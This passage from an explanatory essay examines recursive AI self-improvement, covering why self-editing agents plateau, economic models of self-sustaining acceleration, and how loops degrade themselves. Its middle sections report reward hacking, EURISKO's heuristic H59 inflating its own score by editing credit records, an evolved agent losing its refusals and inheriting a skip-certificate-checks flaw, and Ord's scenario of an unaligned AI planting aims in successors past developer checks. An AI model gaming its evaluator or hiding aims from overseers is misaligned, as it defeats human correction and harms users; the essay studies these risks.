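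Other self-improvement methods have also stalled early. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, as a method that stopped improving after a few rounds. It also cites a 2024 study in which models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Both results come from much older models, so they are better evidence that a loop needs reliable feedback than that today's agents will stall at the same point.

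### Why more agents did not help

If one agent gets stuck, a company might ask thirty agents and pick the best answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from a group cannot raise the maximum quality above what the group's best member could reach alone. The group can reach that maximum sooner, because it tries several approaches at once.

This limit applies to the best achievable quality, and a group of agents can still solve more tasks in total than any one member. If one agent can fix only fault A and another only fault B, the pair can fix both, provided they have some way to recognise the correct patch, such as a reliable test.

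A group of agents might choose an answer by majority vote. The vote gets every task right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each one, so the agents need to make different mistakes. The SWE-bench experiment had 30 agents, which combined two models from one company with three kinds of feedback and five runs each. Their failures were mostly on the same tasks. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks (42 per cent), including some that none of the agents solved.

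The average agent failed on about 36 per cent of tasks. If the agents had failed independently at that rate, at least half would have failed on only about 4 of the 55 tasks. Running the same models again mostly produced the same failures. The experiment did not include agents from different companies, whose failures might differ more. Those failures would probably still overlap somewhat, because some tasks are hard for all agents.

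### The experiment that could settle the cause

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run an experiment that would keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. The first version of the agent would have no tools. The second could run tests, the third could also search the code, and the fourth could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every version would attempt the same tasks and complete every round, even after a success.

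The researchers would record the gain in each round and the share of tasks that each version solved at least once in many attempts. They would use that share as a proxy for the set of reachable changes, which they cannot measure directly. If their theory is right, the first three versions will each level off, but the better-equipped ones will solve tasks that the others never solve. Only the fourth could improve past its own plateau during a run. The theory is wrong if better tools do not make any new tasks solvable. It is also wrong if every version slows down as human programmers do, whatever tools it has, because ordinary editing habits could then explain the pattern.

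## The argument that the loop damages itself

The third position is more pessimistic than the view that a tool levels off and keeps its gains. It holds that a tool that edits itself can end up worse than it started without anyone noticing, because it also edits the part that detects errors. A spell-checker has the same weakness on a small scale, since it stops flagging a misspelt word once someone adds that word to its dictionary.

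The coding agent described earlier wrote a script to run a project's tests before every submission. Suppose a later edit makes the script skip any test that takes more than a minute. The agent finishes more tasks per hour, so its score rises and the loop keeps the edit. Faults that only the skipped tests would have caught now get through, including faults in the agent's own code.

A loop can damage itself in four ways:

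- It accepts a harmful change by mistake.
- Its score drifts away from what the score was meant to measure.
- A change weakens its ability to find and repair faults.
- A flaw or an unwanted aim passes to every later version.

### Harmful changes that pass every test

A change can be safe when the evaluator tests it and become dangerous later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that control access to protected actions. The original program checked the user's permission before every action. One rewrite used less computation by saving the answer and checking again only when the version number on the user's access token changed. This rewrite passed every test.

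After four generations, the researchers changed the environment so that permission could depend on something outside the token, such as a grant that someone else could withdraw without changing the version number. The evolved program then allowed unauthorised actions in 22 of the 24 runs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by not completing permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original program still worked in every run.

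Even rare mistakes add up over many changes. If each accepted change has a 2 per cent chance of hidden harm, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful change in 50 is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each change independently has a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error after 200 changes is 98 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent over 50 changes, the error rate per change would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent.

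The evaluator has a large effect on this rate. If a tenth of proposals are harmful, and the evaluator rejects four in five of the harmful ones and accepts everything else, about 2 per cent of the accepted changes are harmful. If it rejects only three in five, the rate roughly doubles, and the chance that 50 accepted changes include at least one harmful one rises to nearly 90 per cent.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. When one blind spot lets several through, harmful changes come in clusters. This makes the chance of having no harmful changes higher than the formula implies, but a loop that has one probably has more. A single harmful change also doesn't mean the loop is collapsing, since nearly all useful software contains bugs. The danger depends on whether the loop removes faults as fast as it adds them.

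### A score that drifts from its purpose

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) gives the example of a training strategy that raises the target score while reducing the variety of solutions by 4 per cent and accuracy on hard cases by 1 per cent. A system that records only the score will choose the strategy again. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a related loss, in which adapting to new tasks erodes skills an agent had already mastered. Reward hacking is a more extreme case, because the higher score does not reflect better performance.

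*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of this kind in a coding agent. The agent worked through a benchmark of software faults for three rounds and saved notes on which strategies had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent beforehand to 54.4 per cent with the notes available, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The benchmark did not measure refusals, so the loop had no mechanism for preserving them. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour, but somebody would first have to notice the loss.

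### EURISKO

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, shows how a loop can corrupt its own scoring without any intention to cheat. Its creator, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had earlier built AM, which explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's main limit seemed to be that it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat designed EURISKO to invent them. Its heuristics could edit other heuristics, and each had a "worth" of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

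Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* reports some successes. The program designed fleets that won a national space wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. It could also learn from a bad edit. In one case it loosened a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions, found the new version no better, deleted it and wrote new rules against such changes.

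Other faults were harder to remove. A heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see why. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added, so he finally moved a small part of the code to a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not change.

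Another of EURISKO's heuristics was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first.

EURISKO also depended on regular human repair. During the fleet-design work, which took 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat went through the results each morning and removed heuristics he thought were wrong. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament win. When the program tried to modify its own control code, it always introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to its poor grasp of programming. Today's models program far better, so that failure is weak evidence about them. H59 is still relevant because it succeeded by changing the records that determined its score, and any system with access to its own evaluator could do the same.

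### When damage reaches the repair system

A toy model shows when a loop of this kind stays stable. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each round of changes adds one hidden fault on average, and the tool finds and fixes a share of the faults it already has. With no faults, that share would be 30 per cent. Each hidden fault lowers it by 2 percentage points, because some of the damage affects the tests and debugging tools. If H is the number of hidden faults, then:

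H in the next round = H + 1 − H × (0.30 − 0.02H)

| Hidden faults | Share found each round | Faults repaired | Faults added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.52 | 1 | +0.48 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 14% | 1.12 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 6% | 0.72 | 1 | +0.28 |
| 15 | 0% | 0 | 1 | +1.00 |

If a tool starts with no faults, the number rises towards five and stays there. If a bad update raises it to eight, repairs outpace new damage and the number falls back to five. Above ten, the tool has lost so much of its ability to detect faults that damage outpaces repair, and the number keeps growing. A single update with six hidden faults could therefore start this growth in a stable tool by raising the number from five to eleven.

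The number of changes per round also matters, because repairs in this model never exceed 1.125 faults a round. If the tool made 20 per cent more changes per round, with the same error rate and no extra repair work, it would add 1.2 faults a round, and unrepaired faults would keep accumulating.

The tipping point exists only because damage lowers detection. If an outside checker always found 30 per cent of the faults, the number of faults would settle at about 3.3 and return there after any shock. The model cannot predict when an actual tool would fail, because it treats all faults as equally serious and nobody has measured how strongly real faults weaken detection.

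An experiment with a medical agent shows a similar contrast between stable and unstable loops. In *MedRSI*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let OpenHands, a general software agent, build diagnostic tools in response to its own mistakes. When the agent adopted promising tools immediately, its accuracy peaked at 87.0 per cent in round 7 and fell to 72.7 per cent by round 30, when it had 60 tools. In the stable version, each tool first had to improve results across three later groups of patients without making the remaining errors more harmful on average. That agent reached 94.4 per cent accuracy with 18 tools.

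A bad tool in this system affects the next diagnosis, and its outputs also enter the records the agent uses to decide what to build next. As Wu and colleagues point out, an unstable tool can therefore change the direction of later improvement. Learning the correct diagnosis from a reliable outside source after each case did not stop the agent from adopting tools too quickly.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that improve a system's performance now can make it worse at learning from later corrections. People might then find a fault and still be unable to remove it through training.

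### Flaws that every successor inherits

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system that rewrites both its task-solver and its improver. Roesner and Kohno contaminated the system's benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a program cannot verify in the normal way. The improver added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect a program from connecting to an impostor. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. Further rounds on a clean benchmark did not remove the problem, presumably because skipping the checks did not lower the agent's score.

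An AI system might also plant a flaw on purpose. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let "a single unaligned AI" deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. One generation would need to have an aim its developers do not want, do enough of the work on the next generation to pass that aim on, and get it past the developers' checks. Each new generation could then do the same for its successor. Ord offers this as one reason to consider restricting self-improvement and does not estimate how likely it is.

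The corruption can be unintentional. In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark write that today's rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors. They also consider the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find better ways to align the next ones. They admit that people might not have the tools to tell which is happening.

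*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not change its goals if it understands the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its present goals. This is some reassurance that an agent's goals won't drift, but an agent with a harmful goal would preserve that too. The paper also shows that an agent unaware that it can modify itself may do so by accident and perform badly.

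The certificate experiment is good evidence that later versions can inherit a flaw, but not that a model would choose to plant one. Ord's scenario is therefore based on argument rather than observation.

### Yampolskiy's limits

Before any of these agents existed, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that self-improving software in general can accumulate damage. He compared bugs to mutations. Bugs that do no visible harm are hard to detect, so they can build up over generations until the software malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely.

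He also gives reasons why a system may be a poor judge of its own changes. Every change is a trade-off, and there is no obvious way to rank a program that is better at chess against one better at poker. To become more intelligent, a system has to test for abilities above its own level. The part in overall charge has no higher part to judge it. And as a system grows more complex, it may lose the ability to understand itself.

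Testing abilities above one's own level is less of a problem for coding tools than for general intelligence, because checking a program is often easier than writing it. A simple test can confirm that a sorting program works, even if the tester could never have invented the method. The problem of comparing trade-offs is harder to avoid, as in the case of the agent that lost its refusals.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program that cannot solve a problem can rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along. This is unconvincing because the same reasoning implies that a student who will learn calculus next year can already do calculus.

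### Why ordinary software survives its bugs

One objection is that programmers introduce errors every day and software rarely collapses. Users report failures, tests catch many others, and developers can restore an earlier version after a bad change. AI can strengthen this process. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. If tools get better at finding faults as they improve, self-improvement could make the loop more stable.

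This reply is persuasive for faults that cause visible failures and that people can check from outside the loop. It assumes that someone notices the harm, that the tool has not weakened the checks, that people remove the faults they find, and that repairs keep pace with new changes.

The permission experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how that last assumption can fail. In a longer version, the search could choose from an archive of earlier programs. After the rules changed, 22 of 48 runs kept selecting the same unsafe programs because these still had high scores from the old tests. Each of those 22 runs had a correct program in its archive. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 runs selected programs that passed the current tests, though separate tests still found unsafe behaviour in three. In other runs, the evaluator correctly rejected the current program and every proposed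 replacement, but under the loop's rules, the current program kept running.

This reply is weakest against Ord's scenario, because an AI system trying to influence its successors might write changes that look harmless to reviewers, whereas ordinary bugs aren't hidden on purpose.

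## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

Gains compound only if each improvement speeds up research more than it makes the next one harder. Economists have long compared these two effects in other industries, and several papers from 2026 apply their methods to AI.

These papers examine self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. Fast progress alone doesn't show it, because AI companies have been adding people and chips every year.

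### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort becomes new technology. Applied to AI, it reads:

Ȧ = c × Lᵖ × A¹⁻ᵇ

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when researchers can reach the same capability with half the training computation. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a year. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that reflects their productivity.

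The exponent p allows for duplicated work. If p is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent b reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If p and b are both 1, each doubling of A takes twice as many researcher-years as the previous doubling.

A laboratory with a fixed staff then makes the same absolute progress each year. If A goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 and then to 33. To keep the growth rate steady, the laboratory has to double its staff each time A doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady growth has required more and more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. As long as b is above zero, a fixed number of human researchers cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration.

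### Adding AI to the research staff

Now suppose, as in Eth and Davidson's scenario, that AI systems do the research and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. L then becomes K × A, where K is computing power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation, which becomes:

Ȧ = c × Kᵖ × A¹⁺ᵖ⁻ᵇ

The growth rate is Ȧ divided by A, so it now varies with A to the power p − b. If p is larger than b, growth speeds up as A rises, because the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. The earlier toy model of researchers writing papers is the case where p = 1. Progress sped up when each doubling needed 1.5 times as many papers as the last (b of about 0.58), and slowed when each doubling needed three times as many (b of about 1.58).

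This version assumes that AI can do all the research and that a better algorithm is worth the same as extra copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues avoid both assumptions by treating the feedback as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. In their model, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links. Existing progress also affects new progress directly, mainly by using up the easy ideas, and this effect is the 1 − b in Jones's equation. Acceleration sustains itself when:

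direct effect + (capability's response to efficiency × progress's response to capability) > 1

The left-hand side is the total elasticity of new progress to existing progress. The threshold is one because the growth rate is the ratio of new progress to existing efficiency. If both rise by 1 per cent, the growth rate stays the same. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and new progress rises by 1.2 per cent, the growth rate goes up by about 0.2 per cent.

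For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability adds 0.3 per cent to new progress. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, so growth slows. If a later generation of coding agents raises the 0.3 to 0.45, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

### Fifteen per cent a point

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

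return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

The return to research equals p divided by b. During steady growth, it also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, the index rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training computation, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. In the units of their formula, that makes the third factor about 6.5. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per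 cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart.

The actual productivity gain per point seems to have been below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, or about 9 per cent a point. At the threshold rate, productivity would have risen about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they call the calculation very rough.

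### Why the answer could change

The comparison is sensitive to how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates disagree. If research inputs triple each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All three growth rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At the highest rate, the reported 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. If inputs had grown fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, each point would need to add about 23 per cent. That possibility matters because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

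The reported productivity gain is uncertain too. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI timelines, put the speed-up in coding at about twofold, which would mean about 4 per cent per point. Research also does not speed up as much as engineers do, because it depends on experiments as well as labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold.

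These doubts make the true average more likely to be below 9 per cent than above it. But the figure could have risen over time. If the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20 per cent, and the last 8 supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15 per cent a point, almost exactly the threshold.

METR found evidence of such a rise when it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. Most of the benefit came from AI helping researchers, because AI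 could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

Faster progress does not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because it could be a one-off gain of the kind Lambert expects. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the index nearly doubled in April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

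### A second calibration

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more open answer by separating capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power provides on those tasks. The feedback sustains itself only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks, so the automated workforce never grows.

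Efficiency and capability have separate returns, and both must be above one for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, so each doubling of accumulated research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the doubling needed. The estimate for capability, 3.45, relies on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete, and on an assumption that each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

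The uncertainty is very large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them. The inputs are noisy and come from different periods, so this figure is not a forecast. The return on efficiency was usually the lower of the two. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

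The two calibrations conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI has helped research so far, while Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process leads if automation continues at recent rates. The feedback could be too weak today and still become strong enough later. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be an important obstacle.

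### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to a single improvement as it passes through the loop. The result is a reproduction number, which plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor:

reproduction number = share of gains that survive × feedback gain ÷ hardening

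The feedback gain is how much a more capable system could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Some of that benefit never reaches the next system, because proposed changes fail tests, wait for review or do not work in a full training run. The share that survives depends on the whole development process, so a laboratory where people review every change quickly can have a higher share than a fully automated one where most of the output fails. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult.

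Suppose 60 per cent of the gains survive, the feedback gain is 2 and hardening is 1. The reproduction number is:

0.6 × 2 ÷ 1 = 1.2

An improvement worth 1 unit leads to another worth 1.2, then 1.44, then about 1.73. Now suppose the agents begin to write code that reviewers cannot trust, and a third of the gains that used to survive fail the checks. The surviving share falls to 40 per cent:

0.4 × 2 ÷ 1 = 0.8

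The later gains are now 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, so the effect fades. The agents are just as capable as before, but less of their work reaches their successors. Approving changes more freely would help only if the extra changes worked, since a faulty change does not improve the next system.

Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. On this scale, the speed of capability progress is the growth rate of efficiency. If there is no delay in the loop, a small rise in capability changes that growth rate in two ways. The surviving feedback raises it and hardening lowers it, so:

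total elasticity = 1 + surviving feedback − hardening

The total elasticity and the reproduction number are each above one exactly when surviving feedback exceeds hardening, though their values can differ. If surviving feedback is 0.6 and hardening is 0.5, for instance, the reproduction number is 1.2 and the total elasticity is 1.1. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, surviving feedback is p and hardening is b, so the condition is again that p exceeds b.

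A reproduction number above one today can fall below one later. If hardening in the first example rose from 1 to 1.5, the reproduction number would drop from 1.2 to 0.8 with no change in the tools. A scientific breakthrough could raise it again by making easier improvements available. Burtsev therefore expects that acceleration could come in separate episodes.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, where the number never reaches one, feedback shortens the time to an advanced level of capability from 96 years to 74. These figures depend on invented inputs, but they illustrate that weak feedback can add up over decades.

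### More computing power and linked laboratories

In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the computing power speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory does more research each month, so it benefits from feedback sooner, but it also uses up easy ideas sooner. If each gain leads to another only 0.8 times as large, the gains arrive and fade more quickly. Jones's equation gives the same result, because computing power multiplies the whole right-hand side and leaves the exponent on A unchanged.

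Extra chips can change the number indirectly. They might shorten the queue for tests, so that more improvements survive, or let agents do research they could not do before. Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, so computing power is no longer an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the others. It would be slower than a software-only loop, because a company has to earn or raise the money and then build the data centres.

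Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none of them would cross it alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.3 units at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory has a reproduction number of 0.8 by itself, but if both start with one unit, each gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next round, and the gains grow.

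For larger groups, Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which gains eventually multiply each round. In one comparison, three laboratories that shared a lot took 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, while three secretive ones took 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how strongly real laboratories help each other, but they show that checking each company separately could miss a loop that runs through all of them.

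### Narrow and broad acceleration

A loop could also sustain itself without making AI much more useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones to feed back into research.

Narrow acceleration is more likely at first, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct. It is much harder to check whether a medical service has improved or a business plan is sound. AI might therefore improve quickly in software and mathematics while progress stays slow in fields where results are harder to check. Broad capability would also accelerate if efficiency gains kept carrying over to it at the same rate. It might not accelerate if, for example, progress in other fields needed data that a coding agent cannot produce.

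Even within software, AI might help with only some of the work. If a piece of code already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, an agent can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve hold it back. A spurt could last longer if advances in one area help in others. For example, an agent working on a narrow benchmark might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

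### Generation time

When the exponent on A in Jones's equation is above one, the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote, meaning A would pass every finite level before a fixed date. This assumes that feedback is continuous. In practice, an improvement takes time to help make the next one, a delay that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. It might be seconds for a change to a scaffold, months for a new training method and decades for a new way of making chips.

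If the generation time never falls below some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains are. A loop that takes a month runs only 24 times in two years, and each run adds a finite amount, so the total is finite even if every run squares A.

An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, so the generation time must approach zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote.

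Once rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough, the gain per round does not have to grow, and adding one unit each round would be enough to sustain the feedback. This differs from the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, which is driven by ever larger improvements.

Toby Ord, who proved the result, thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the slow human steps, settle into a faster exponential and finally flatten. That would still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

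Delay also limits the speed of ordinary compounding. Burtsev shows that, however much research a laboratory does, a self-amplifying gain cannot grow faster than ln(R) ÷ τ a year, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay in years. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum. A laboratory could therefore be past the threshold for a year or more before anyone could tell its progress from ordinary growth.

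### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection to acceleration from software alone, which Eth and Davidson partly accept, is that experiments compete for a fixed supply of chips. How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose more promising experiments or learn as much from smaller ones, which would make labour and computing power substitutes. If the two are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the inputs are good substitutes, acceleration needs only the earlier condition that p exceeds b. If they are complements and the number of chips is fixed, b must be below zero, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. If b were below zero, human researchers could produce an explosion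 without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between two inputs when relative prices change. A value above one means that the inputs are substitutes, and a value below one means that they are complements. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers:

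| How they counted experiments | Estimated elasticity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total research computing | 2.58 | Labour and computing power are substitutes |
| Number of experiments near the size of a leading model | −0.10 | Labour and experiments are strong complements |

A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The answers differ because leading models have grown so much that experiments of that size became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power became far cheaper. Companies bought much more computing power per employee as its relative price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. But they also kept paying for the large experiments as those became more expensive, as they would if the experiments were essential.

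Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. In their second version, the number of large experiments therefore never changes. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A different ratio would not affect the results if it had stayed constant, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

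Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, but this does not help if the leading models grow as fast as the algorithms improve, because each experiment then has to grow too. A company could keep its models the same size and run more experiments on them. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have worked best in very large training runs, so progress at a fixed size might be slower. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of that evidence, that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different methods.

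Running agents for longer does not easily solve the problem either. In a METR test from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human work fell much more slowly. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, so it is only modest evidence about what larger teams of agents could do.

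### What to measure

The most direct test would be a randomised experiment inside an AI company. Some teams would get the newest model and others the previous one, with equal staff and chips, and the company would compare how much each group improved its algorithms. This would measure the gain per point of capability without relying on engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

Companies could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing figures they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much computation they used to train recent models, which would show how fast efficiency is growing, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth of efficiency alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all five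 other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

Resolving the dispute over chips requires a different experiment, in which teams receive randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Using AI labour in place of human labour could reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or twice both. If doubling both would help far more than doubling either one, labour and chips are complements.

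To estimate the reproduction number, a company would also have to record what share of AI-made improvements reach the next model and how long that takes. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. Measuring how gains spread between companies would be harder, because no single company sees the whole network.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose measuring the percentage change in the speed of improvement for each 1 per cent rise in capability. A value that stays above one would indicate runaway growth. The test is attractive because it uses benchmark scores, power use and data, which companies already log. But if a company is also adding staff and chips, the value will include their effect as well as the feedback from AI.

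Measurements over a limited period cannot prove that growth will continue towards an asymptote, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached. An elasticity above one would still be evidence of acceleration during that period. Laboratories would need to repeat the measurement with each new model to see whether the feedback was getting stronger or reaching its limits.

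## Whether coding tools that rewrite themselves become better at it

AI companies often get better tools at the same time as they add staff and chips, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A coding agent that edits its own scaffold is easier to study, because researchers can keep the model and budget the same, change only which version of the agent does the editing, and see which version makes better changes. Self-editing agents have become much better at coding tasks since 2023, but only a few experiments have tested whether they also became better at editing their own scaffolds.

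### The common algorithm

Nearly all of these systems use the propose-and-test loop described earlier. Each round starts with an existing version of the agent, the parent. An editor, often the parent itself, changes a copy of the parent's code. The system then tests the new version, the child, and keeps or discards it. Many rounds produce a family tree of agents, and the best one is the result.

Keeping only the best edits raises a tool's score even when the edits are random, so a rising score does not show that the tool is getting better at rewriting itself. Suppose edits change the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tests are accurate, the best of ten edits will raise the score by about 7.7 points on average, and the next round can start from that higher score.

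### STOP and SICA

The first of these systems to use a language model was STOP. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program, the seed improver, that asks a model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the seed improver its own code to improve. An improver's score, û, was the average quality of the solutions it produced on a set of tasks. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, then:

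Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

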